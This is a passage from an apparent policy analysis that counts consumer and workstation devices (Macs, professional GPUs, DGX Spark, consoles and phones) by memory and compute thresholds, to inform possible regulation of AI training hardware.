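NVIDIA advertises 4,000 trillion operations per second for the RTX PRO 6000, again a 4-bit figure with sparsity. A hardware database, *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Full Specs*, lists 251.9 TFLOP/s with a 32-bit running total and 503.8 with a 16-bit one. That would mean NVIDIA slowed 32-bit running totals on this card, as it did on its gaming cards. It didn't do that to its earlier professional cards, so the higher figure may be right. Either way, the card is between the 200 and 1,000 TFLOP/s steps.

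NVIDIA lists a 4-bit speed of up to 1,000 TFLOP/s for the DGX Spark. A user who asked for the 16-bit speeds on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Detailed Compute Performance Metrics for DGX Spark*, had found no document listing them. Dividing the 4-bit speed by 16, the ratio for the RTX 5090, gives 62.5 TFLOP/s. That is too low, because the 1,700 tokens per second that Schultheis and Alistarh measured on this machine require about 71 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. Dividing by 8, which assumes that keeping totals in 32 bits doesn't slow the chip, gives 125 TFLOP/s.

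The Ryzen figure is 40 graphics units times 512 operations per cycle times 2.9 billion cycles per second. The Mac figures start from the M4 Max, whose graphics cores reach about 16.5 TFLOP/s. MacRumors lists the M5 Max as up to 3.9 times faster at AI, which suggests about 64 TFLOP/s with 40 graphics cores. The other M5 estimates scale with the number of cores. These estimates could easily be a quarter too high or too low, since a speed-up in AI software isn't the same as a speed-up in matrix arithmetic.

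Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* notes that the machine has as many graphics cores as an RTX 5070. The RTX 5070 can read its dedicated memory at 672 GB per second, while the DGX Spark has 273 GB per second shared across the whole computer. This difference matters most when a model is generating text, because the computer must read all the weights again for each token. If each ran a model that filled its own memory, an RTX 5090 could produce at most 56 tokens per second, a 128 GB Mac Studio about five, and a DGX Spark or Ryzen AI Max about two.

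### How fast these machines fine-tune

Training depends less on bandwidth, since a chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, the DGX Spark trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 63% of the speed of an RTX 4090 in 16-bit arithmetic, and at 56% in mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The Swiss German speech recogniser mentioned earlier took about three days to train in full on a DGX Spark.

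The times given here for the other machines are calculations. The example is LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which takes 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

| Device | Assumed peak (TFLOP/s) | Hours at 20% to 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 64 | 23 to 69 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 59 | 25 to 75 |
| MacBook Air, M5 | 16 | 93 to 280 |

A MacBook Air would probably be at or beyond the slow end, because it has no fan and can't hold its top speed for days. It could still finish the job in a week or two if its owner could spare it for that long.

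### How many Macs are in use?

Apple began replacing Intel's processors with its own chips in November 2020. Most of the Intel models had little graphics power, so the count starts with Apple's chips. The market research firm IDC estimates Mac shipments. Its estimate for late 2020 appears in Display Daily's *Growth Streak for Traditional PCs Continues During Holiday Quarter of 2021*, and its estimate for 2021 appears in IDC's *PC Shipments Continued to Slump During the Holiday Quarter* (2023). IDC's *Worldwide PC Shipments Declined 2.7% Year Over Year* (2024) covers 2022 and 2023. *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) covers 2024 and 2025.

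| Period | Macs shipped (millions, IDC) | With Apple's chips (estimate) | Still in use (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2020 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 27.9 | 21.0 | 14.5 |
| 2022 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 23.3 |
| 2023 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| 2024 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| 2025 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| January to September 2026 | 18.3 (partly estimated) | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Total | 151.4 | 138 | 127 |

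The 2026 figure combines three quarters. It assumes no growth in the first quarter. *Apple Mac Shipments Defy Global PC Slump With 10% Growth* (iClarified, 2026) reports 10.1% growth in the second, and IDC counted 5.9 million Macs in the third (Mendes, 2026).

The last column uses an average life of six years, which is AI Impacts' best guess for graphics processors. With an average of four and a half years, 104 million of these Macs would still be in use, and 138 million would be if none had been thrown away. AI Impacts' low figure of three years seems too short for a laptop.

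Other firms' estimates are both lower and higher than IDC's. Gartner put Apple's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 6.7 million, compared with IDC's 7.1 million. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s Mac increases share of worldwide personal computer market to 11.7%* (2026) reports that the firm Omdia estimated Apple's market share at 11.7% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with IDC's 9.5%.

IDC's recent figures may be too low. *MacBook Neo、2027年の出荷は1,600万台で2倍か* (2026), a post on the Japanese blog 男子ハック, reports that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, called fiscal 2026 the company's best year ever for Mac sales. IDC's figures, combined with the estimates above, give only about 25 million Macs for that fiscal year, fewer than in 2021. If Ternus meant units rather than revenue, the table is missing a few million recent Macs.

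### The 2024 change in standard memory

The result depends more on how much memory Macs have than on how many Macs there are. Apple doesn't publish sales by model, as 男子ハック notes, so its accounts don't show how many buyers paid for extra memory. The shares below are therefore assumptions with wide ranges.

Before November 2024, the cheapest version of most Macs had 8 GB of memory. Apple then raised the minimum to 16 GB across its range, which moved its basic laptops above the 16 GB step. That minimum lasted until March 2026, when Apple launched the MacBook Neo, a cheap laptop with an iPhone chip and 8 GB. The Neo was soon outselling the MacBook Air and MacBook Pro, according to *MacBook Neo sales blast past Apple's pricier laptops* (Pandey, 2026).

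Lilly (2026), in *Apple's MacBook Neo Tipped For 2X Shipments And More RAM In 2027*, cites an estimate that just under 8 million Neos will ship in 2026. Lee (2026), in *MacBook Neo drives Apple notebook shipments up 10%*, reported that a chip shortage had made an earlier forecast of 10 million hard to meet. If shipments are spread evenly over the ten months from March, about 5.5 million Neos would ship by the end of September, or 30% of the Macs shipped that year.

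The 127 million Macs in use therefore fall into three groups: about 78 million sold before the change, 43 million sold since with at least 16 GB, and 5.5 million Neos. The table applies an assumed share to each of the first two groups. Ranges are in brackets.

| Memory step | Share of Macs sold before the change | Share sold since, without Neos | Macs in use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 35% (25 to 50%) | 100% | 70 (56 to 88) |
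| 24 GB | 8% (4 to 15%) | 25% (12 to 40%) | 17 (7 to 31) |
| 32 GB | 6% (3 to 12%) | 10% (5 to 18%) | 9 (4 to 19) |
| 96 GB | 0.3% (0.1 to 0.8%) | 0.6% (0.2 to 1.5%) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.4) |

If buyers had kept choosing 16 GB or more at the old rate of 35%, only about 15 million of the 43 million newer Macs would have that much memory. The change in standard memory added the other 28 million (range 21 to 32 million), nearly as many devices as all the gaming cards with 16 GB.

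Few Macs have 96 GB of memory or more because only the most expensive chips allow it, and during the memory shortage Apple sometimes didn't offer it even with those chips. Apple withdrew the 128 GB option for the M4 Max Mac Studio in May 2026, according to MacRumors' *2025 vs. 2026 Mac Studio Buyer's Guide*, and iClarified (2026) reports that it also removed the 512 GB option for the M3 Ultra. Apple brought both sizes back with the models it launched in August.

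A 16 GB Mac also has less memory available for graphics than a 16 GB graphics card. The operating system and other programs need part of the shared pool, and on Macs with less memory, macOS by default lets the graphics processor use only about two thirds of it, or roughly 11 GB out of 16. Shared memory caused a similar problem in the Steam survey. The census counts the whole pool because owners can raise the limit with a single command. If it counted only the default allowance, a Mac would need 24 GB to reach the 16 GB level, and the count would fall from 70 million to about 17 million.

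### Speed separates the Macs

The graphics processors in Macs had no separate circuits for matrix multiplication until the M5, which Apple introduced in October 2025. Among earlier chips, only the largest, the Max and Ultra versions, reached 10 TFLOP/s. If 4% of older Macs have one of these chips, with a range of 2 to 8%, about 4 million such Macs are in use. Every M5 seems to exceed that level, and Apple had probably sold about 10 million M5 Macs by September. The total is about 14 million Macs, with a range of 10 to 22 million.

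Very few of these machines reach the higher levels. Perhaps half a million Macs with an M5 Max or Ultra reach 50 TFLOP/s. The cheaper M5 Max, with 32 graphics cores, is so close to 50 that a small error in its estimated speed could put it below that level. Only the M5 Ultra reaches 100 TFLOP/s, and it had been on sale for about five weeks by the end of September. There may be 20,000 of them, but that number is only a guess.

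These figures leave out the NPU. Apple rated the NPU in its first Mac chip at 11 trillion operations per second, so counting NPUs might put nearly all 127 million Macs above the lowest speed level.

### Professional cards

The estimate for professional cards is based on assumed shipments, not a published count. If companies have bought 6 million a year, including the chips in mobile workstations, and keep them for five years, about 30 million are in use. Most are modest, because many engineers only need certified drivers for their design software. The estimate assumes that 40% (12 million) have at least 8 GB of memory, 15% (4.5 million) at least 16 GB, 6% (1.8 million) at least 24 GB and 3% (0.9 million) at least 32 GB. Each count could be half or twice the figure given.

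NVIDIA's revenue allows a rough check on the last figure, which implies sales of about 180,000 such cards a year. At $4,000 each, those sales would bring in about $720 million, which is plausible for a business with annual revenue of roughly $2 billion or more.

Among NVIDIA's workstation cards, only the RTX PRO 6000 reaches 96 GB. The next model down, the RTX PRO 5000, has 48 or 72 GB (NVIDIA, 2026). If the RTX PRO 6000 sells for $7,000 and accounts for a third of $2 to 3 billion in yearly revenue, NVIDIA has sold about 140,000 to 210,000 of them since spring 2025. The count uses 200,000, with a range of 100,000 to 400,000.

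CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM* lists the speed of the previous generation's graphics cores. A card's 16-bit matrix speed is four times that figure, or twice if keeping running totals in 32 bits slows the card.

| Card (previous generation) | Graphics cores (TFLOP/s) | Dense 16-bit throughput, estimated range (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000 | 91.1 | 182 to 364 |
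| RTX 5000 | 65.3 | 131 to 261 |
| RTX 4500 | 39.6 | 79 to 158 |
| RTX 4000 | 26.7 | 53 to 107 |

All four reach 50 TFLOP/s. Because of the uncertainty about the running total, the RTX 6000 and RTX 5000 could fall above or below 200 TFLOP/s, and the other two could fall above or below 100. The count therefore assumes about 4 million professional cards at 50 TFLOP/s, 1.5 million at 100 and 0.5 million at 200, though the last figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 million.

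### Windows and Linux machines with unified memory

This section covers three product lines. AMD's Ryzen AI Max went on sale in early 2025 in small desktops and a few laptops, and NVIDIA's DGX Spark followed that autumn. RTX Spark is NVIDIA's version for ordinary Windows computers, with up to 128 GB of memory according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*. The first RTX Spark laptops shipped on 16 October, too late for a September count. They start at $2,599 (Roach, 2026, *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*).

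The unit numbers for the other two are guesses based on their prices and the small number of models. They are 500,000 Ryzen AI Max machines (range 200,000 to 1.5 million) and 150,000 of the DGX Spark and its close copies from other brands (range 50,000 to 400,000). Two fifths of the Ryzen machines might have 128 GB. Even at the high end, this group is small compared with the Macs, but it makes up about a third of the devices with at least 96 GB.

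The census leaves out ordinary laptops with integrated graphics, a much larger group whose processors and graphics also share memory. By IDC's figures, companies other than Apple shipped about a billion computers from 2022 to 2025. If just a third of them had at least 16 GB of memory and no graphics card, a definition of unified memory that included those machines would add over 300 million to the count. Some of the newer ones also reach 10 TFLOP/s. A regulator would have to exclude them explicitly, perhaps by memory bandwidth, or accept a count several times as high at the lowest levels.

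### The count at each step

All figures are estimates, in millions. The last column adds the low estimates and the high estimates separately, so its ranges are wider than the likely ranges.

| Step | Macs | Professional cards | Other unified-memory machines | All (low to high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 127 | 12 | 0.7 | 140 (110 to 164) |
| 16 GB | 70 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 75 (59 to 99) |
| 24 GB | 17 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 19 (8 to 36) |
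| 32 GB | 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 11 (4 to 22) |
| 96 GB | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 10 TFLOP/s | 14 | 12 | 0.7 | 27 (16 to 48) |
| 50 TFLOP/s | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 (2.4 to 10) |
| 100 TFLOP/s | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.7 (0.8 to 4) |
| 200 TFLOP/s | none | 0.5 | none | 0.5 (0.2 to 1.5) |
| 1,000 TFLOP/s | none | none | none | 0 |

Workstations and unified-memory computers outnumber gaming cards by about ten to one at the 32 GB level, but gaming cards outnumber them by about the same ratio at 100 TFLOP/s.

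### A machine that only one of two rules covers

A rule covering devices with at least 96 GB of memory would apply to about a million devices. Also requiring 200 TFLOP/s would reduce that to about 200,000, nearly all of them RTX PRO 6000 cards. The DGX Spark has 128 GB but only about 125 TFLOP/s, so the added requirement would exclude it.

Whether this is a good exemption depends on what the owner might do with the machine. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 100 million tokens takes 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. In 4 bits, the weights take up 35 GB, which fits easily on the DGX Spark but is too much for an RTX 5090 unless the program keeps some of them in main memory. At the 71 TFLOP/s the DGX Spark achieved in Schultheis and Alistarh's test, the job would take about four and a half days. An RTX PRO 6000 would need one to two days at the same utilisation. A difference of three days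 would probably not deter someone who wanted the result, so for fine-tuning, the speed condition exempts machines that are nearly as useful as the ones it covers.

By contrast, training a model from scratch with 10^24 FLOP would take a single DGX Spark about 450 years. It would take roughly three DGX Sparks to match one RTX 5090 at the speed Luo and colleagues reached. A regulator worried about people pooling devices for large training runs could exempt the DGX Spark and most Macs with little downside, and would do better to watch the faster gaming cards.

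The cluster limit proposed by Scher and colleagues has the same mismatch. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each would exceed the limit's memory threshold of 1,280 GB, if the draft's unfinished definition of an AI chip included them. Their combined speed would be about 390 TFLOP/s, or two fifths of the speed of one H100.

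## Do game consoles and phones belong in the count?

At the lowest memory level, 8 GB, the census so far includes about 290 million graphics cards and computers. Adding consoles and phones would raise the total to about 2.35 billion. At 24 GB or 50 TFLOP/s, adding them would hardly change the count, because almost no console or phone reaches either level.

A regulator should probably leave consoles and phones out of the count. A console is fast enough to be useful but normally runs only software its maker has approved. A phone can run a training program, but slowly and with little memory.

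### How many consoles are in use?

Sony had sold 97.9 million PlayStation 5s by the end of September 2026 and passed 100 million by 10 November, according to Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Business Data & Sales*. These are sales to shops, including refurbished consoles. If PS5s last as long as Macs, about 90 million are still in use (range 75 to 98 million).

Sony doesn't give separate sales figures for the PS5 Pro, a faster version launched in November 2024. The Pro made up 13% of US PS5 sales in 2025, according to data from the market research firm Circana reported in eTeknix's *PS5 Pro Accounts for 13% of U.S. PlayStation 5 Sales in 2025*. Sony sold 32.5 million PS5s of all models from October 2024 to September 2026, so the same share worldwide would mean about 4.2 million Pros. *7% of PS5 Owners Have Purchased a PS Portal in the US* (D'Angelo, 2026) puts the Pro at 3% of all PS5s ever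 sold in the US. If that share held worldwide, Sony would have sold just under 3 million Pros by the end of 2025.

Forecasts from 2024 were higher, but they covered the console's whole life. D'Angelo's *Analyst Predicts PS5 to Sell 106.9M by 2029* reports Ampere Analysis's forecast of 12.8 million Pros sold by 2029. D'Angelo's *Analyst Predicts PS5 Pro to Sell Over 10 Million Lifetime* reports Niko Partners' forecast that the Pro would make up about 10% of all PS5 sales. The census uses 4 million Pros, with a range of 3 to 6 million.

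Microsoft doesn't publish console sales, but Daniel Ahmad of Niko Partners estimates that it has sold 38 million Series X and cheaper Series S consoles combined (Gilbert, 2026, *Xbox Series X|S Estimated At 38M Sales*). The split matters because the Series X is three times as fast. Circana found that 66% of the Xbox consoles sold in the US in 2025 had no disc drive, according to eTeknix. These include every Series S and some versions of the Series X, so the Series S made up at most 66% of those sales. If the Series S makes up 55% of the total and 33 million of the 38 million consoles are still in use, about 18 million Series S and 15 million Series X consoles are in use.

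Nintendo had sold 26.35 million Switch 2s by the end of September, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026). The original Switch has only 4 GB of memory and reaches none of the levels in the census.

Handheld gaming PCs such as Valve's Steam Deck are a much smaller group. If companies have sold about 2 million a year since the Steam Deck came out in early 2022, there are about 9 million (range 6 to 13 million).

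### Where consoles fall on the steps

The CPU and GPU in each console share one pool of memory, and the operating system reserves part of it. The throughput figures in the table are estimates, as are the usable memory figures for the PS5, PS5 Pro and Series X.

| Device | In use (millions) | Memory (GB) | Usable by games (GB) | Dense 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 | 86 | 16 | 12.5 | 21 |
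| PS5 Pro | 4 | 16 | 13.5 | 33 or more |
| Xbox Series X | 15 | 16 | 13.5 | 24 |
| Xbox Series S | 18 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Switch 2 | 26 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Handheld PCs | 9 | mostly 16 | owner can adjust | 3 to 17 |

Press Start (2025) gives the 8 GB figure for the Series S, and TweakTown's *Nintendo Switch 2 specs confirmed* gives the 9 GB figure for the Switch 2.

The graphics cores in the PS5 and the Xbox consoles do 16-bit arithmetic at twice their 32-bit speed, so their 16-bit throughput is double the figure that Sony and Microsoft advertise. Even without the doubling, the PS5's advertised 10.3 TFLOP/s is just above the 10 TFLOP/s level.

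The Switch 2 is harder to place. TweakTown puts its graphics speed at 3.07 TFLOP/s when connected to a television. Nintendo Life's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2025) lists 1,536 graphics cores of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which also includes the RTX 3070. The RTX 3070's 16-bit matrix speed is twice its graphics speed, and the same ratio would give the Switch 2 a matrix speed of about 6 TFLOP/s. If NVIDIA didn't slow 32-bit running totals on the Switch 2's chip, its matrix speed would be about 12 TFLOP/s, and 26 million more devices would be above the line.

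Sony advertises the PS5 Pro's AI speed as 300 trillion operations per second, but that figure counts 8-bit operations, partly for a kind of calculation common in image processing. Doubling the console's graphics speed of 16.7 TFLOP/s gives an estimate of 33 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. The true figure could be above 50 if its special matrix instructions also speed up 16-bit operations. Wccftech's *PS5 Pro Lead Architect Mark Cerny Unveils ‘Codename Amethyst’ ML Collaboration* also describes memory access as a bottleneck for the Pro's machine learning.

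Whether reserved memory counts makes a large difference at the 16 GB level. About 105 million PS5 and Series X consoles reach that level by installed memory, but none do by usable memory. Console owners, unlike Mac owners, can't change how much memory programs get, so usable memory is the fairer measure for consoles.

### How many phones have enough memory?

Manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. If a phone stays in use for four years on average, about 4.8 billion are in use. An average of 3.3 years would give 4 billion, and 4.7 years would give 5.6 billion.

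The estimates of memory shares are rougher. Many mid-range Android phones have had 8 GB for several years, while most cheap phones and older iPhones have less. Apple made 8 GB standard with the iPhone 16 in 2024 and put 12 GB in the iPhone 17 Pro a year later. Phones with 16 GB are mostly expensive Android models.

| Memory | Assumed share of phones | Phones in use (millions, estimate) |
|---|---|---|
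| 8 GB | 40% (25 to 50%) | 1,900 (1,000 to 2,800) |
| 12 GB | 9% (5 to 15%) | 430 (200 to 840) |
| 16 GB | 1.5% (0.7 to 3%) | 70 (30 to 170) |
| 24 GB | 0.05% (0.02 to 0.1%) | 2 (1 to 6) |

An app can use much less memory than the phone has. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) found that an iPhone 17 Pro shuts down any app that uses more than about 6 GB of its 12 GB, and the app in the paper needed special permission from Apple to use that much. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 10.2 GB available on a 16 GB Android phone before loading a model. Roughly 6 GB was unavailable on each phone. A threshold of 8 GB of usable memory would therefore cover mainly phones with 16 GB or more, reducing the count from 1.9 billion to about 70 million.

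### What an NPU's rating measures

Phone makers advertise the speed of NPUs in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), usually counting operations on 8-bit integers. Apple rated the NPU in the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 TOPS. Soon afterwards, it rated a similar NPU in its M3 laptop chip at 18, presumably because it counted 8-bit operations for the phone and 16-bit operations for the laptop. Listing both figures together would make the phone's NPU look about twice as fast.

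Halving an NPU's 8-bit rating still doesn't give its training speed. Zheng and colleagues measured the NPUs in two OnePlus phones with recent Qualcomm chips. In a typical 16-bit multiplication from the forward pass, the older phone reached 4.65 TFLOP/s and the newer one about 5.3. The newer one's best reported result was 13 TFLOP/s. But when the older phone trained a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA, it processed about 52 tokens per second, which works out to only 0.8 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. The phone's main processor had to do the work that the NPU couldn't, which took much of the time.

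Low precision can also damage training. The NPU may round a very small gradient to zero, or a sum may be too large for a 16-bit number to hold. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by rescaling each row of gradients before sending it to the NPU. They also found that storing all the weights of one model in 8 bits raised the error in its gradients from 9% to 19%, while 4 bits raised it to 98%. The model had recurrent layers, in which an error in one token carries over to all the later ones. Keeping those layers in 16 bits reduced the error to about 10%.

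If a regulator counted NPUs at their advertised ratings, roughly a billion iPhones alone would exceed 10 TFLOP/s, because Apple's ratings have been above that level since the iPhone 12. Probably no phone exceeds that level if only its graphics processor is counted. The iPhone 17 Pro comes closest, with six graphics cores that should reach about 9.6 TFLOP/s if each is as fast as those in the M5 Mac chip. That estimate is too close to 10 to be sure, and if it is slightly low, perhaps 150 million recent iPhone Pros exceed 10 TFLOP/s.

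### What developers can run on a phone

The standard software for a phone's NPU can run a model but not train it, because it has no function for the backward pass, which multiplies by the same weights in the other direction. A developer could change the weights slightly, run the model again and estimate the gradients from the difference in results. In a test where models had to choose tags for films, models trained this way scored 35% to 38%, hardly better than untrained models (32% to 37%). Models trained normally on the phones scored 58% to 61%.

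Zheng and colleagues added the missing backward multiplication by modifying llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. The limit on training with these NPUs was therefore in the software, and a determined developer can remove it.

The other route is the graphics processor, which Geyko and colleagues used through MLX, Apple's programming library for AI. The iPhone 17 Pro's graphics cores contain matrix circuits that Apple calls Neural Accelerators, which are separate from the NPU.

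Even here, most of the software isn't ready for training. In August 2026, the researchers read the code of MLX and ten other programs, looking for a fast way to do the backward pass with quantised weights. Of the ten, only ExecuTorch had one, added in July. MLX also had one, but it was faulty and never used. After the researchers repaired it, training ran 1.47 times as fast and used a third less energy. MLX now includes the repair.

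On Android phones, the graphics processor did much worse than the NPU. Zheng and colleagues ran an existing program, QVAC Fabric, on the graphics processors of the same two OnePlus phones. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 to 5 tokens per second, compared with 65 to 73 for their NPU method, and every attempt on the older phone crashed within about six minutes. The iPhone's graphics processor trained a model of similar size at over 80 tokens per second, so the poor results are probably due to the software and to graphics cores without matrix circuits, rather than to graphics processors in general.

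Phones can also train small models using only their main processor. In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained several this way, including GPT-2 and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. To save memory, their program moves the weights it isn't using to the phone's storage. Of the 13 earlier methods they reviewed for fine-tuning on personal devices, only two had been tested on real phones. Seven had been tested in simulations, and the other four on computers or developer boards.

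### Heat and batteries

The two most detailed tests both used LoRA. The table gives the results for the main model in each.

| | iPhone 17 Pro | OnePlus 13T and OnePlus 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Geyko and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
| Installed memory | 12 GB | 16 GB |
| Model size | 3 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Hardware used for training | Graphics processor | NPU and main processor |
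| Tokens per second, cool | 166 | 48 to 53, with an external cooler |
| Tokens per second, warm | 83 to 89 | 27 (OnePlus 15) |
| Energy per token | 0.04 joules | 0.23 joules (OnePlus 15) |

Both phones lost about half their speed to heat. The iPhone slowed down within minutes and stayed slow for the rest of the run. Geyko and colleagues tried pausing after every step, and training in bursts with rests in between, but every schedule completed less training per hour than running continuously. Without its cooler, the OnePlus 15 reached the temperature state Android calls "severe" after about 18 minutes. The program then had to pause whenever the phone became too warm, so it trained only 64% of the time.

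The battery is a tighter limit. A full charge lasted for about 1.3 million tokens on the iPhone. Training on one person's 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a charge. With 987 reviews, a full battery ran out when training was just over half done. The app also had to stay open with the screen on during training, because iOS wouldn't let it use the graphics processor in the background.

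While plugged in, the iPhone would need about 13 days to train this 3-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. An RTX 4090 gaming card at 40% utilisation would need about five hours, making it roughly 60 times as fast.

Phones are even less suited to larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model fit on the iPhone only when texts were limited to 256 tokens, and nearly all the reviews were longer than that. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on the 16 GB phones left less than 2 GB of memory free. A 9-billion-parameter model left only 1.5 GB free on one of them before training began.

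Still, on the film-tagging task, adapters trained on the OnePlus phones scored within about one percentage point of adapters trained on an RTX 5090. Geyko and colleagues also found no loss of quality on the iPhone. So a phone can adapt a small model to its owner's writing or tastes overnight, which is the use both groups intended.

### The PlayStation 3 cluster

The best argument for including consoles is that people have built a supercomputer out of them. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built the Condor Cluster from about 1,760 PlayStation 3s, together with ordinary servers and graphics processors. It had a peak speed of about 500 TFLOP/s and cost around $2 million, far less than a conventional supercomputer of that speed. The laboratory used it for tasks such as processing radar images and recognising patterns.

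This was possible because Sony originally allowed PlayStation 3 owners to install Linux. Sony removed the option in a software update in April 2010, before the laboratory had finished the cluster. Consoles without the update still worked, but suitable replacements became harder to find.

Buying consoles for their computing power makes much less sense now. The whole Condor Cluster had about the same 32-bit speed as five RTX 5090s. About ten PS5s would match the dense 16-bit throughput of one RTX 5090, but at $500 each they would cost two and a half times the card's launch price. They would also have to exchange data over a network.

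Software is a bigger obstacle. The PS5 doesn't officially run Linux, and Microsoft's developer mode for the Xbox lets an owner's programs use only part of the machine. Hackers have broken the protection on some PS5s with old system software, but a laboratory or company that wanted computing power is unlikely to rely on that. These restrictions don't apply to handheld PCs, which run Windows or Linux and can use the same software as a laptop.

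It doesn't apply very well to phones either. Geyko and colleagues trained their model inside a normal iPhone app, without breaking any protection. The case for leaving phones out depends on their low sustained speed and limited memory. Both could improve, so the case is weaker in the long run than it looks today.

A rule based only on specifications would account for none of this. For example, the cluster proposal by Scher and colleagues has a memory limit of 1,280 GB. If its definition of AI chips included these devices, 81 PS5s in one building would exceed the limit, and so would 107 iPhone 17 Pros in a shop's stockroom. The consoles would have about a tenth of the computing power that the proposal allows. The draft's unwritten annex would need to deal with phones explicitly.

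### The total with and without each class

The next table gives the estimated number of devices in each class, in millions, by installed memory and without counting NPUs.

| Step | Consoles | Handheld PCs | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 149 (127 to 162) | 9 (6 to 13) | 1,900 (1,000 to 2,800) |
| 16 GB | 105 (84 to 121) | 9 (6 to 13) | 70 (30 to 170) |
| 24 GB | none | 1 (0.5 to 2) | 2 (1 to 6) |
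| 10 TFLOP/s | 105 (84 to 147) | 4 (2 to 7) | 0 (0 to 150) |
| 50 TFLOP/s | 0 (0 to 6) | none | none |

Adding the central estimates to the earlier ones for graphics cards and computers gives these totals, also in millions.

| Step | Cards and computers | With consoles | With handheld PCs | With phones | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 290 | 439 | 299 | 2,190 | 2,350 |
| 16 GB | 106 | 211 | 115 | 176 | 290 |
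| 24 GB | 24 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| 10 TFLOP/s | 197 | 302 | 201 | 197 | 306 |
| 50 TFLOP/s | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The main count excludes all three classes. It leaves out handheld PCs for consistency, because the census also excludes laptops with integrated graphics, which use the same kind of processor.

A regulator who set a limit of 24 GB or 50 TFLOP/s would hardly need an exemption for consoles and phones. With a lower limit, the simplest solution would be to count only the memory that an owner can make available to a program. That would remove every console from the count at a 16 GB limit and about 96% of the phones at an 8 GB limit. It wouldn't help with a limit of 10 TFLOP/s, which would still cover about 105 million consoles. Exempting those would require a separate clause for devices that run only approved software, and a single update from Sony or Microsoft could change which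 consoles qualified.

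## How does the total grow as the threshold falls?

Lowering a memory limit from 96 GB to 8 GB would raise the number of devices it covers from about one million to about 290 million. Lowering a speed limit from 200 to 10 TFLOP/s would raise the number from about 1.5 million to about 197 million. Much of this growth comes in jumps, when the limit reaches a group of popular graphics cards or the standard memory size of a popular laptop.

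### The combined count

The table adds up the estimates, in millions, for gaming cards, professional cards and unified-memory computers in August or September 2026. It leaves out consoles, handheld PCs and phones.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Gaming cards' share of the central count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 180 | 290 | 390 | 52% |
| 16 GB | 72 | 106 | 153 | 29% |
| 24 GB | 10 | 24 | 45 | 20% |
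| 32 GB | 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 9% |
| 96 GB | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | none |
| 10 TFLOP/s | 102 | 197 | 304 | 86% |
| 50 TFLOP/s | 28 | 56 | 92 | 91% |
| 100 TFLOP/s | 9 | 18 | 29 | 90% |
| 200 TFLOP/s | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 67% |
| 1,000 TFLOP/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The low and high columns again add up the low and high estimates for each class, so the true totals are probably well inside these ranges.

The last column matters for anyone writing a rule because, from 16 GB upwards, a memory limit mostly covers Macs, while a speed limit mostly covers gaming cards. Two limits that cover similar numbers of devices can therefore affect very different people.

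Some devices appear in more than one source. Gaming laptops are in both Valve's survey and IDC's shipment figures, but the census counts each laptop once because it takes them only from Valve and uses IDC's figures only for Macs. The high estimates for gaming cards originally counted Macs twice, because Valve's memory figures for November 2025 include them. Removing these Macs lowers the high totals by about 7 million at 8 GB, 0.9 million at 24 GB and 0.5 million at 32 GB, and the table already includes this correction.

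Professional cards might also be counted twice, because Jon Peddie Research's figures for desktop graphics cards, which helped to estimate the number of gaming PCs, may include them. If they do, and about 20 million professional cards are in desktops, the counts of gaming cards are roughly a tenth too high. The table has no correction for this because the error would be much smaller than the uncertainty in the number of gaming PCs.

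### Where the count jumps

The steps are uneven. Going from 16 to 8 GB halves the limit, but going from 32 to 24 GB lowers it by only a quarter. To compare them fairly, one can calculate how much the count would grow if it kept rising at the same rate until the limit had fallen by half:

**growth per halving = growth ^ (log 2 ÷ log (old limit ÷ new limit))**

For example, the count grows 4.4-fold as the threshold falls from 24 to 16 GB, a factor of 1.5. Halving the threshold is equivalent to 1.71 such steps, so the growth per halving is 4.4^1.71, or about 12-fold. The table gives the results, calculated from unrounded figures.

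| Limit lowered | Devices added (millions) | Growth | Growth per halving | Main products added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 to 32 GB | 11 | 11-fold | 4.5-fold | Macs with 32 to 64 GB |
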